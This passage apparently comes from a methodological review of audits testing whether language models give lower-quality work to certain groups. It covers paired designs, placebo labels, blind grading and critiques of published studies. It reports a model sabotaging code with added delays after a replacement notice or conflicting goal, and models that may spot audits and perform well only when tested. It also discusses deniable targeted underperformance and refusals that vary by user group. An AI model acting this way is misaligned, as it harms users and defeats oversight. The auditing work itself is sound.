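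Complaints from many users are also hard to interpret unless someone compares their number with a baseline. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that intermittently made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. The first complaints were difficult to tell apart from the normal variation in feedback. The same difficulty arose in spring 2026, when several changes reduced quality for different parts of Claude's traffic at different times. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first could not reproduce the problems in internal use or tests. Although these drops were accidental and Anthropic had far more data than any customer, it took the company weeks to establish that they were real.

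## How small a drop goes unnoticed when the same tasks are run under different group labels?

An auditor who can rerun tasks can use a paired comparison, which runs each task under both group labels. In the running example of 500 tasks, this lowers the smallest detectable drop from 7.1 points to 3.8 with one run per label, and to 1.7 with ten.

### Why task difficulty cancels out

Every score is the prompt's expected score plus a random part, so the difference between two labels on one task is

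difference = (expected score under A − expected score under B) + (luck under A − luck under B)

A hard task has a low expected score under both labels, so subtracting one label's score from the other's removes the difficulty they share. Because both groups have the same tasks, a lower score for one group can't be blamed on harder tasks.

Some noise remains. Each difference contains the luck of two separate runs, so the within-prompt variance counts twice. The effect of the label may also differ from task to task, which is called *label-by-task variation*. Miller gives a formula that includes both. If the within-prompt variance is the same under the two labels, it becomes

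standard error of the paired difference = √[(label-by-task variance + 2 × within-prompt variance / K) / n]

Suppose a targeted drop lowers the success probability by 0.05 on each of the four web-development tasks. The label-by-task variance is then zero because the effect is the same on every task, and enough runs would reveal a uniform drop of any size. If the model instead does worse only on the payment page, by 0.20, the average drop is still 0.05 but the label-by-task variance is 0.0075. The measured average now depends on how many payment pages the auditor included, and rerunning the same tasks doesn't change that.

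### The limit for 500 tasks

The within-prompt variance in the running example is 0.04. We assume a label-by-task variance of 0.01, which means that the label's effect has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across tasks.

| Runs per label | Variance of the difference per task | Smallest detectable drop | Tasks needed to detect a 2-point drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 3.8 points | 1,760 |
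| 10 | 0.018 | 1.7 points | 350 |
| Unlimited | 0.01 | 1.25 points | 200 |

With pairing, unlimited runs lower the detection limit by two thirds, because most of the remaining noise is random variation between runs of the same task, whereas without pairing they lowered it only from 7.1 points to 6.1, because most of the noise came from the choice of tasks.

If the auditor has enough tasks, adding new ones still improves precision more per run than repeating old ones. Detecting a two-point drop takes about 3,500 runs in total when each task is run once under each label, but about 7,000 when each is run ten times. Reruns are useful when tasks are scarce, and the auditor needs a few reruns to separate sampling noise from label-by-task variation.

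The results depend on the assumed label-by-task variance, especially when there are many runs. The next table shows the smallest detectable drop for 500 tasks under three assumptions.

| Standard deviation of the label's effect across tasks | One run per label | Ten runs | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 3.5 points | 1.1 points | 0 |
| 10 points | 3.8 points | 1.7 points | 1.25 points |
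| 20 points | 4.3 points | 2.7 points | 2.5 points |

An auditor who only wants to know whether the label affects the model's performance on these 500 tasks can use the first row, because label-by-task variation is not noise when the tasks are fixed. A hundred runs per label would lower the limit to about 0.35 points. A difference found this way might not appear in the organisation's other work.

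Rerunning a few tasks can make results look more precise than they are. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) gave models written medical cases and changed only the patient's race and sex, or name. Their first study used six cases, with 30 or 60 pairs of answers for each comparison. If every pair counted as independent, the study could detect differences of about 4 to 14 percentage points in how often a model recommended a strong opioid. When the researchers treated each case as one unit, the 95% confidence intervals extended as far as −25 and +20 points. Their second study added 50 clinician-written cases.

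### Evidence from pairs of models

Wang measured the noise that remains after pairing by comparing many pairs of models on the same questions. At ordinary temperatures, the differences between models usually had more within-prompt noise than between-prompt noise. Pairing and averaging therefore work well together, as Wang's approximate figures for HumanEval's 164 problems show. The last column is the standard error multiplied by 2.8.

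| Method | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for significance | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 6 points | 12 points | 17 points |
| Unpaired, many runs | 4 points | 8 points | 11 points |
| Paired, one run | 4 points | 8 points | 11 points |
| Paired, many runs | 1–2 points | 2–4 points | 3–6 points |

Wang compared different models, so applying these results to one model under two labels is an inference. The paper's most relevant comparison is between two training runs that started from the same version of a model. On the software problems of SWE-Bench Verified, the between-prompt standard error of their difference was about a sixth of the within-prompt standard error. For finished models on MATH500, the between-prompt error was usually less than half the within-prompt error. A single model has the same weights under both labels,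 so its expected scores should agree at least as closely, unless the label affects some kinds of task much more than others.

With one run per label, the assumed label-by-task variance of 0.01 gives a ratio of about 0.35, between these two results. At a ratio of one sixth, unlimited runs would lower the limit for 500 tasks to about 0.6 points.

However, the assumption about luck may be too optimistic. Wang's rule of thumb is that the variance of a paired difference, with one run each, is close to p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate. For a pass rate of 80% this is 0.16, and the smallest detectable drop would be 5.0 points. The running example has a variance of only 0.09 because its ICC of 0.75 implies less variation from luck.

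### Giving both labels the same luck

An auditor can reduce the sampling noise in a comparison without adding runs by using the same random numbers on both sides. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) do this in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*.

One common way of sampling a token is to add a random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and pick the token with the highest total. Normally each run has its own random numbers. In *coupled generation* the two runs share them, so whenever both runs have the same token probabilities, they also pick the same token. Each run on its own still follows the model's usual probabilities, so the expected scores don't change. Only the variance of the difference does:

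variance with separate luck = variance with shared luck + 2 × covariance of the scores under shared luck

Suppose a model answers a true-or-false question correctly with a probability of 0.90 under one label and 0.85 under the other. If the two runs in each pair use separate random numbers, exactly one answer is right in 22% of pairs. If they share random numbers, this happens in only 5% of pairs, and the wrong answer is always the one under the second label. Sharing random numbers reduces the variance of the difference from 0.2175 to 0.0475, so the same precision takes 78% fewer runs. For answers this short, an auditor who can see the token probabilities should compare them directly instead.

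In experiments with multiple-choice questions, Corvelo Benz and colleagues needed 40% fewer samples to compare Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, and up to 75% fewer for more similar models. On HumanEval, where the answers are whole programs, they still needed fewer samples to compare a Llama model with its lightly compressed copy. They needed just as many for dissimilar models, because the models' scores were no longer correlated.

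Coupling should work well when one model is run under two labels, because only the label can make the token probabilities differ. If it removed half of the sampling variance in the running example, the limit with one run per label would fall from 3.8 points to 2.8.

Coupling helps less once the two texts diverge. After the first different token, the model is choosing between different continuations, so the same random number no longer leads to the same choice. Even one extra word can shift all the later words onto different random numbers. Coupling should therefore help most with short answers and least with long programs or written-out reasoning.

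Young and Matthews's results fit this expectation. They gave both versions of each case the same random seed and counted how often the answer differed between patient identities. When the prompt stated race and sex, the small model Gemma 3 12B changed its opioid decision in 5.7% of pairs with the same seed and 19.3% with different seeds. Such answers were typically under 100 tokens long. Models that reasoned first, typically for 600 tokens or more, showed no benefit from sharing a seed. Across all the settings where a seed could have helped, the median rate with the same seed was 0.89 times the rate with different seeds. Two models that ignored or didn't accept seeds had a ratio of 0.93, so the typical gain was small.

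Shared seeds can also make a model look fairer than it is. With a shared seed, changing the patient's identity changed 5.7% of Gemma's decisions. That figure isn't comparable to the 17.9% of decisions that changed when the researchers reran an identical prompt, because those reruns used different seeds. When the seeds also differed between identities, 19.3% of decisions changed, about the same as the rate for identical prompts.

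### A different label is also a different wording

Even if a careful paired comparison finds a three-point drop too large to be due to chance, the provider can still blame the wording of the prompt. Changing the label changes the prompt, and any change of wording can change the model's answers. Another organisation's name might have lowered the score just as much.

This excuse is plausible for small drops. The Brittlebench tests by Romanou and colleagues included additions to the prompt, such as a persona or an emotional phrase, that left the question unchanged. The most harmful of these additions lowered accuracy by an average of 1.6 points for Claude Opus 4.5, 4.8 points for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 14.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B. A typical addition would lower it less. The results also suggest that a larger drop could go unnoticed in a model that is more sensitive to wording.

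Greedy decoding doesn't remove this sensitivity to small changes in the input. *How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?* (Lu, Schuff and Gurevych, 2023) found that older models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 still changed their predictions under greedy decoding, though less often than under sampling.

With greedy decoding, the effect appears as *flipped pairs*, tasks that pass under one label and fail under the other. According to Wang's formula, the variance of the difference is

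variance per task = share of flipped pairs − (average difference)²

If 8% of 500 pairs flip, the standard error is about 1.26 points and the smallest detectable drop is 3.5 points. Among the 40 flipped pairs, a split of 27 to 13 would be significant at the 5% level, but 26 to 14 would not.

This limit is close to the 3.8 points for one sampled run per label, where about 9% of pairs would differ. Ten sampled runs per label lower the limit to 1.7 points, but ten greedy runs don't lower it if decoding is fully repeatable, because they reproduce the same 40 flips. With greedy decoding, the auditor has to use more tasks, about 1,570 to detect a two-point drop, or reword each task in several ways and use the same rewordings for both labels.

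Much of the effect of wording depends on the task. In tests of four models, Sadrieh (2026), *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, found that the pairing of a particular phrasing with a particular example accounted for 54% of the variability in results for individual examples, and for more than 70% on some tests. A single phrasing was rarely the best or the worst on every example. If group labels behave like phrasings, their effect could also vary substantially from task to task.

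### Placebo labels

An auditor can test the provider's excuse directly by running the same tasks under placebo labels, which are names that should make no difference, and measuring how far the average score moves. If the suspected group's name were interchangeable with 19 placebo names, it would have the lowest average score by chance one time in 20.

Differences among placebo names also limit how small a drop can be detected, however many tasks are run. Suppose each placebo name shifts the average score slightly, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points across names. Comparing one name with another then adds a standard error of 0.7 points. With 500 tasks and ten runs per label, the smallest detectable drop rises from 1.7 points to 2.6. With unlimited tasks, it would still be 2.0 points, or 0.9 if the comparison used five names on each side.

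In their first study, Young and Matthews used two names per group, including Greg Baker and Todd Walsh for White men. On a scale of 0 to 10, Gemma 3 rated the pain of patients with other names 0.133 points higher than Greg Baker's, but only 0.010 points higher than Todd Walsh's. An auditor who used only Greg Baker as the reference could have mistaken the effect of one name for an effect of race or sex.

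An organisation usually has only one name, so an auditor can't average over several. The auditor can vary the form of the name, for example by using an abbreviation or an email domain, and compare the results with those for many placebo organisations. The placebos should be similar in type to the real organisation and have names of similar length and language. An invented company is a poor placebo for a famous one, because the model may respond to fame.

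Paraphrases serve the same purpose when no suitable placebo name exists. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed 14.1%, and chance could explain the difference. Without the paraphrases, readers could have mistaken the 14.9% for evidence that the model was especially sensitive to gender.

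The paraphrase has to change about as much text as the label does. When Yang and colleagues raised the share of changed tokens from 5% to 60%, the share of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to one medical question that changed rose from 6% to 14%. Comparing a one-word label with a long paraphrase would therefore make the label look harmless, while a long description of a group would look harmful if the paraphrase changed only one word.

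Rerunning the unchanged prompt is a weaker check than paraphrasing it. Yang and colleagues tested four kinds of edit, such as removing gender or adding expressive language, on three medical decisions and two Llama models. In 14 of the 24 combinations, the edit changed the answers more than sampling noise could explain. In 12 of those 14, it did not change them significantly more than a paraphrase did. An auditor who had only rerun the unchanged prompt would have attributed all 14 effects to the content of the edit.

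The paraphrase test can still detect real effects. The researchers asked Qwen3-32B whether the subjects of short biographies were professors or nurses. Changing a biography from male to female consistently moved the model's preference towards "nurse", although the final answer changed only 0.7 percentage points more often than with a paraphrase. The researchers found these shifts by reading the token probabilities. Greedy decoding would have hidden most of them because they were too small to change which answer was more probable.

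An auditor should compare the average change in score, including its direction, under the group label and under the placebos, because the share of answers that change doesn't show whether quality fell. Suppose a paraphrase used as a placebo changes 14% of answers, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right, while a group label changes 14%, all from right to wrong. The share of changed answers is the same in both cases, but the pass rate stays the same under the paraphrase and falls by 14 points under the label.

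The label may still have an effect when a result falls within the placebo range. Yang and colleagues note that paraphrases sometimes change the meaning slightly, which inflates the baseline and makes real effects harder to detect. A targeted drop smaller than the usual effect of rewording would remain deniable.

### Audits that measured the noise

Few audits report how often a model changes its answer when nothing in the prompt changes, according to Young and Matthews. They call this rate the noise floor and measured it in all 24 model configurations in their second study. When both comparisons used different seeds, changing the patient's identity altered the answer a median of only 0.5 percentage points more often than rerunning the same prompt, across settings and decisions.

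The noise floor can vary widely between models, and even between tasks within one model. Young and Matthews found in their first study that Ministral 3 14B changed its pain rating in 35% of reruns, while Llama 3.2 3B never did. They also cite an audit by Bellibatlu and colleagues in which a medical agent changed its action in 2.2% of reruns for decisions about intensive care but 17.9% for decisions about controlled drugs. An auditor therefore has to measure the floor on the same model and kind of task as the comparison.

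*Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) tested five models on a selection task, inserting "White", "Black" or a neutral placebo word, "standing", at the same place in the same text. The average change in F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, was +0.025 for "White", +0.102 for "Black" and −0.008 for "standing". Inserting a word was therefore not enough to explain the change for "Black". The smaller change for "White" is harder to interpret, because one placebo word gives little idea of how much the effects of neutral words vary.

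### Graders who cannot see the label

Placebo labels don't protect against a grader who marks down one group's work. The grader would score work under the placebo labels normally, so the resulting gap would look like a targeted drop in the model's quality.

Automated tests of code avoid this problem if they check only what the program does. For other work, the auditor should remove the label from both the prompt and the answer before grading, because models often repeat a client's name in headings, comments and file names. Replacing every client's name with the same neutral one hides the label without making one set of answers look edited. Mixing the two sets in random order prevents a gradual change in the grader's strictness from affecting one group more than the other.

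The auditor can check whether the label is hidden by asking the grader to guess it. With 500 answers, half from each label, random guessing would be right about 50% of the time, with a standard error of 2.2 points. A success rate of 60% would mean something in the answers still reveals the group. That could be a leftover reference to the client, or the drop itself if one group's work is noticeably worse.

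A second judge is a useful check even when the label is hidden. In *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing*, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored the same texts for bias and disagreed in 8 of 40 cases on whether adding a demographic word raised or lowered the score.

### Identity in the work itself

A paired comparison changes the label and keeps the rest of the task the same, so it can only detect a drop that depends on the label. But the rest of the task may also reveal whom the work is for. A request to fix a payment page may contain place names, comments in a particular language or the address of the organisation's website. If the model infers the group from these details, it will do equally poor work under both labels, and the difference in scores will be zero however many tasks the auditor runs.

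Young and Matthews cite research in which models made racially biased decisions based on a writer's dialect alone, and in which nine open-weight models could infer demographic identity from résumés stripped of identifying details. They also cite a study by Tonneau and colleagues, which used more than 14.8 million prompts and found that different cues for the same group had only partly overlapping effects. A test with an explicit label may therefore be weak evidence about a model that responds to indirect cues.

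To test for this, the auditor has to edit the task as well as the label, for example by translating the comments and replacing the place names. The edits may make one version slightly harder, which adds to the label-by-task variation. If the standard deviation of the differences between expected scores rose from 10 points to 20, the limit for 500 tasks with ten runs per label would rise from 1.7 points to 2.7. If the edits made one group's tasks consistently harder, task difficulty would again be an excuse for the gap. Placebo edits, such as translating the comments into the language of an unrelated group, can show how much of the gap comes from editing alone.

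### Tests that look like tests

All these methods also assume that the model performs the same way in an audit as it does for real users. A model that detected the audit and performed at full quality throughout it would show no drop under any label. Adding tasks, runs or placebo names would not correct this error, because they only make the estimate more precise.

A model that handles each request separately can't detect that the auditor has sent the same task under another name. It can only detect an audit from clues within the request, such as an artificial task, an unusually tidy prompt or a label that doesn't fit the rest of the material. Real tasks from an organisation's logs, with their original files and instructions, offer fewer such clues than tasks written for an audit. The provider can see more than the model, because thousands of near-identical requests from one account form an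 obvious pattern. Spreading the requests over several ordinary accounts and a longer period would make them harder to recognise, but an outside auditor still can't be certain that the audit has gone unnoticed.

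## What have tests for group-dependent quality found?

Researchers have found large quality differences in a few older models, but results for newer models are mixed. Most tests ran the same tasks under every group label, but few measured the effect of neutral changes in wording or adjusted for the number of labels they compared.

### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1 on 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as cryptography and database access. The system prompt identified whom the code was for, with labels such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". The firm ran every task five times under each of 121 labels, producing 30,250 replies. Another language model rated how vulnerable the code was from 1 to 5.

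CrowdStrike found vulnerable code in 19% of DeepSeek-R1's replies when the prompt didn't mention a particular group or place, and in 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. It also reported significantly less secure code when the prompt mentioned the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost never refused. CrowdStrike ran the open weights directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app can't explain these results.

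The firm describes the effect as a long-term average, so a single user would be unlikely to notice it.

### Checking the headline figure

Fifty tasks with five runs each give 250 replies per label. If the replies were independent and none were refusals, the 8.2-point gap between 19% and 27.2% would have a standard error of about 3.75 points. The gap would then be 2.2 standard errors, which is significant at the 5% level for a single comparison.

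However, CrowdStrike could have compared 120 labels with the baseline. If no label had any effect, chance would still produce three or four gaps at least this large, about half of them towards less secure code. Keeping the risk of any false alarm across all 120 comparisons at 5% requires a gap of about 3.5 standard errors. CrowdStrike would not need this stricter threshold if it had chosen this one label in advance, but it does not report having done so.

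The choice of baseline also matters. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* summarises figures from CrowdStrike's tests that the *Washington Post* published earlier. When asked for code for an industrial control system, DeepSeek wrote flawed code 22.8% of the time with no political label and 42.1% when the request was labelled as coming from the Islamic State. The table is based on the assumption that these figures come from the same kind of test, with 250 replies per label.

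| Comparison | Gap | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Control system in Tibet and no label | 8.2 points | 2.2 |
| The same, if the 19% baseline were exact | 8.2 points | 2.9 |
| Control system in Tibet and control system anywhere | 4.4 points | 1.1 |
| Islamic State and control system anywhere | 19.3 points | 3.4–4.7 |

Nearly half of the headline gap may therefore come from the words "industrial control system" rather than from Tibet. The result for the Islamic State is much stronger. Its range depends on whether the percentage covers all 250 replies or only the roughly 98 that would remain after the model refused 61% of requests.

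A task-by-task analysis could give much stronger evidence for the Tibet result, because the model attempted the same 50 tasks under every label. At an ICC of 0.74, the median for the LeetCode problems, the 8.2-point gap would be 4.3 standard errors if the label had the same effect on every task. It would be 3.4 standard errors if the effect had a standard deviation of 10 points across tasks, and 2.4 if the standard deviation were 20 points. CrowdStrike published no results for individual tasks, so outsiders can't tell which case applies.

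Pooling labels would also make smaller differences detectable. The published list fits a design with 13 named organisations and every combination of 12 general settings and nine places or groups, where "none" is one of the 12 settings and one of the nine places or groups. Tibet would then appear in 12 labels and 3,000 replies. If those replies were independent, comparing them with the 3,000 that mention no place or group could detect a difference of about 3 percentage points. CrowdStrike may have relied on such a comparison when it stated that Tibet had a significant effect, but it did not publish the pooled rates.

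Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected that CrowdStrike had picked out especially bad results. Uren noted that the firm gave a vulnerability rate for one very specific Tibetan customer but none for Taiwan, Hong Kong or other customers in Tibet.

The judge adds more uncertainty. It agreed with a human annotator on 91% of 85 replies, but that is fewer than one reply per label, too few to show whether it was equally strict across labels. If it misjudged 9% of both secure and insecure code, the true rates would be about 12% and 22%, a wider gap than the one measured. But if it saw the label and judged Tibetan customers' code more strictly, it could have created some of the gap. CrowdStrike does not report hiding the label from the judge.

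Refusals can also make a comparison unequal. If the model refuses some tasks for Falun Gong but not for other customers, the remaining code comes from a different mix of tasks. Any difference in quality could then be blamed on harder tasks, unless the analyst compares only tasks that the model completed under both labels.

Even an irrelevant change to the prompt can make a model's code less secure. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports this effect after small random changes, in models including Qwen3-Coder-30B. CrowdStrike's 13 named organisations could have served as placebo labels, but the firm did not publish a separate rate for each.

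### Attempts to repeat the result

In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, forum user gersonkroiz reports a failed replication from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The team compared two of CrowdStrike's political labels with a control label on 20 tasks, with five runs each. An automated judge's ratings showed no noticeable difference, either on the 1-to-5 scale or on a yes-or-no question about a particular flaw.

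This is weak evidence against CrowdStrike's finding. The team's judge rated about 85% of the code as vulnerable even without a political label, so the rate could rise by at most 15 points. With 100 replies per label, the smallest detectable rise would be about 14 points without pairing. Pairing would lower it to about 10 points, assuming, as before, an ICC of 0.74 and an effect that varies by 10 points across tasks. The test would probably have missed an effect of 8 points.

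The gap between baselines of 85% and 19% also suggests that the two teams used very different tasks or standards. CrowdStrike did not publish enough detail for a close replication, and gersonkroiz warned that the MATS team lacked a security background.

The team also replaced the judge with static analysis, which uses software to scan code for known flaws without running it. They again found no noticeable difference across 282 samples. If each label had 282 replies and a baseline near 19%, an unpaired test could detect a rise of about 9 percentage points. DeepSeek-R1 solved ordinary programming problems normally under the political labels. A second group of researchers also failed to reproduce CrowdStrike's result.

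### Newer coding models

The closest follow-up on newer models is Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026). The US consultancy tested four Chinese models (DeepSeek V4-Pro, MiniMax M2.5, Qwen3-Coder and Kimi K2.5) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It used eight coding tasks and 27 labels, four of which named neutral customers, such as a local restaurant and a football fan club. It repeated key tests up to 15 times.

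The consultancy reported that three of the four Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when the task was labelled as being for a US federal agency than when it had no label. Their vulnerability scores rose by 130%, 20% and 5%. The score of the fourth, Kimi, did not change, and the American model's score fell by 18%.

The 130% increase is too large to dismiss lightly, but the smaller changes are harder to interpret. If a score can fall by 18% without any targeting, a rise of 5% or 20% could also be chance. Booz Allen scored only 1,016 of its 3,389 runs because of refusals. An even spread over five models and 27 labels would give fewer than eight scored runs per combination, but the consultancy concentrated its repeats on key tests.

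The result also differs from CrowdStrike's tests, in which American customers got the most secure code, according to Tom's Hardware. The models and labels were different, so both results could be correct. Together they don't yet show that Chinese models consistently serve the same customers badly.

*When does Claude sabotage code?* found no clear relationship between how Claude Sonnet 4 ranked companies and the quality of the code it wrote for them. The researcher asked the model to choose between pairs of companies 50,000 times and used the choices to rank 100 of them. The model then wrote the same eight functions for each company, whose name appeared only in a copyright notice at the top of the file. The correlation between a company's rank and the share of tests its code passed was 0.03, which chance could easily explain. Running time and memory use showed no relationship with rank either.

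With 100 companies, a correlation would have to be about 0.28 for the test to detect it 80% of the time. A drop for one company would hardly affect the correlation, so the test is better at finding a general preference than a single target.

The pass rate may also have been too insensitive to detect drops in quality. In a separate part of the study, Claude received a prompt containing a goal that conflicted with the company's plans or a notice that another model would replace it. Claude then often sabotaged the code openly, for example by adding delays, but the average pass rate stayed high because the functions were easy. It was therefore important to measure running time as well.

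### Users described in a short biography

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2026; preprint 2024) is the best-known test of whether answer quality depends on the type of user. The researchers gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, all now several generations old, multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA and from SciQ, a set of science exam questions. They placed a short biography of the user before each question and ran every experiment four times at the default temperature.

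All three models were less accurate on TruthfulQA for users described as less educated or as non-native speakers of English. The researchers also wrote pairs of biographies that differed in little except education. The table shows the percentage of SciQ questions that each model answered correctly.

| Biography | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 88.7 | 95.6 |
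| United States, more educated | 95.4 | 67.4 | 94.1 |
| United States, less educated | 96.2 | 74.3 | 91.7 |
| Iran, more educated | 96.0 | 77.0 | 94.8 |
| Iran, less educated | 95.4 | 66.0 | 69.3 |

Claude's accuracy fell by 26 points for the less educated Iranian user but by less than one point for the more educated one, so neither the presence of a biography nor the mention of Iran can explain the larger drop. GPT-4's scores hardly changed, although other biographies of less educated users lowered its SciQ score by 2 to 3 points.

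Llama's results show why comparing scores against a no-biography baseline can mislead. Its score fell by 21 points for the more educated American, almost as much as for the less educated Iranian. Most of that fall probably came from adding any biography of this kind rather than from the user's group. On TruthfulQA, Llama did better with each of the four biographies than with none.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested each biography separately against the version without one and did not report a correction for multiple comparisons. Their tables on education and country contain 96 such comparisons and mark differences with p-values below 0.1. Chance alone would produce about ten marked differences, but the tables have 39 marked drops and seven marked gains. Random variation is therefore a poor explanation for the overall pattern, though it could account for some of the smaller drops.

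Refusals caused part of Claude's loss of accuracy. Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% of questions asked without a user biography, and it often answered the same questions for other users. Its accuracy fell by about 11 points on average across the five biographies of less educated foreign users in the tables. If both averages cover similar biographies, the 7.3-point increase in refusals could account for more than half of that loss.

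### Newer models and the way users write

Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, tested whether such differences depend on what users say about themselves or on how they write. They asked Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B to complete 2,219 sentence fragments from Wikipedia on sensitive topics. In three versions of the prompt, the user claimed to be a white, Black or Singaporean male sales executive. The others had no biography, and the instruction was in standard English, African American Vernacular English or Singaporean English.

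Compared with biographies that used the word "White", Gemma refused 7.5 percentage points more often when the word was "Black" and 1.8 points less often when it was "Singaporean". Qwen never refused. Only one word differed between the biographies, so neither task difficulty nor a general effect of biographies can explain Gemma's results. However, the researchers did not test a placebo word in the same place.

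Almost 98% of the refusals were indirect, such as a request for the full prompt. Gemma gave 630 of these to the self-described Black user, 116 to the user writing in African American dialect, and 95 to the user writing in standard English with no biography. Stating an identity made far more difference than writing in dialect. An auditor who looked only for explicit refusals would have found 38 cases in the whole experiment.

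Writing style mattered more in a larger test. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, created 190,911 variants of real users' writing requests and tested 34 open-weight models. Reply quality differed substantially between the most and least fluent prompts. The replies reflected weaknesses in the prompts' vocabulary and rhetoric, but did not copy their spelling mistakes. People who write less fluently could therefore receive worse work even if they don't mention their nationality or education.

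*Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) found that Llama 3 and Qwen3 changed their answers according to the identity implied by a user's writing. In some applications they did so on more than half of the questions, though a changed answer isn't necessarily worse.

In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026), GPT-4 and a Llama model refused none of 30 career-advice prompts for any of eight identity groups, although tone and hedging varied. Thirty prompts are too few to rule out rare refusals, because a model that refused 9% of the time would answer all 30 about one time in 17.

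*A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' performance by the countries and organisations that a text was about. F1 scores were lower for countries in the poorest quarter by GDP and for some non-Western and state-owned companies. The pattern held across models, languages and versions of the prompt. A company whose documents mostly concern such countries could therefore get worse results even if the model ignored who the customer was.

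### Two large audits with null results

The most thorough null result comes from Young and Matthews, whose second study covered 17 models, including DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 mini. They varied the patient rather than the user. Of 1,386 comparisons, 25 had a p-value below 0.05, and none remained significant after correction for all the comparisons in the study.

A less strict correction, applied separately to each model and outcome, left six significant differences. In all six, the models rated pain higher or offered opioids more often for Black patients than for white men. The researchers had expected any difference to be in the opposite direction, because doctors have historically undertreated Black patients' pain.

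Young and Matthews also calculated how large a difference their data could rule out. On the 50 clinician-written cases, they could rule out differences in pain ratings of more than about a quarter of a point on the 10-point scale, but only differences of more than about 16 percentage points in how often the model offered opioids. In more than half of the tests on these cases, the model offered white men an opioid at least 95% of the time, which left little room for it to offer one to any other group more often.

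An early version of their test included the patient's own pain rating, and two of the four models copied that number every time, so the test could hardly have detected a difference. The researchers removed the rating before the main tests.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, changing only the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction. They also added artificial disparities of known size and recovered those sizes, which makes their null result more convincing than one from a test not shown to detect differences.

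When the models compared candidates side by side, their preference for the first one listed was as large as any demographic effect the researchers measured. The models nearly always recognised audits whose purpose was obvious, so these results may not apply when a model doesn't suspect it is being tested.

### Missing points and wrong points

A model can do worse work for someone by leaving things out, even if everything it includes is correct. In a 2026 forum post, researchers tested this with 494 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical advice. They wrote two versions of each prompt, with the same medical question in both. One version implied that the user was malicious, for example by mentioning fake receipts for charity donations, and the other gave an innocent detail of similar length.

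The researchers ran each version four times. They removed refusals and replies that were mainly about ethics, along with the matching replies to the other version. The remaining replies to malicious users were shorter, made fewer points and scored slightly lower. But when the two replies contradicted each other, the reply to the malicious user was no more likely to be wrong. Results were similar for models that other developers had modified to never refuse.

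A single score can hide this distinction. Suppose a good medical reply should make ten points:

| Reply | Points made | Correct points | Coverage | Correctness | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 8 | 8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Short | 6 | 6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Flawed | 8 | 6 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.6 |

Coverage is the share of expected points that the reply makes, and correctness is the share of the points made that are right. The total score is coverage times correctness. The short reply and the flawed reply have the same total, but only the flawed one could lead the user to act on bad advice. A checker who measured only correctness would miss the drop in the short reply.

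Omissions are also easier to excuse than errors such as a wrong dose, which a user can look up and prove. When a reply leaves out a warning, the user has no false statement to check, and the provider can call the reply concise. HealthBench tends to reward longer replies, so part of the drop it measured may reflect shorter replies rather than less useful ones. In code, an omission can be as serious as an error. When CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek-R1 for a website for a Uyghur group, one version had working pages but no login check, so anyone could open the administrator's panel.

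The malicious wording had less effect on other tasks. In literature reviews, models cited fewer papers and made fewer claims, though not consistently, and the share of invented papers did not consistently change. On multiple-choice questions, where a model can't give a partial answer, accuracy stayed the same except for two Llama 3.1 models, which more often put their answers in the wrong format for the malicious user. Their correctly formatted answers were just as accurate. A small programming experiment found no difference.

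These results suggest that an auditor should record refusals, coverage and correctness separately. The auditor should also check whether the label changes how much detail a user would reasonably want. In an early version of the literature test, the malicious user was writing a social media post and the innocent one a professional report, so a shorter answer to the malicious user may have suited the request. The researchers rewrote the prompts to remove this difference.

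### How the tests compare

The table lists the precautions the researchers reported. Fixed answers and automatic tests count as blind grading because the group label can't influence them.

| Test | Same tasks | Runs per prompt | Placebo or control | Correction for many comparisons | Blind grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Yes | 5 | No label; other organisations' rates unpublished | Not reported | Not reported |
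| gersonkroiz | Yes | 5 in the main test | One control label | Not reported | Static analysis only |
| Booz Allen | Yes | Up to 15 | Four neutral customers | Not reported | Not reported |
| *When does Claude sabotage code?* | Yes | Not reported | 100 companies compared | Not needed, no significant results | Yes |
| Poole-Dayan and colleagues | Yes | 4 | No biography | Not reported | Yes, for accuracy |
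| Haq and Saldías | Yes | 1 | No biography | Not reported | Yes |
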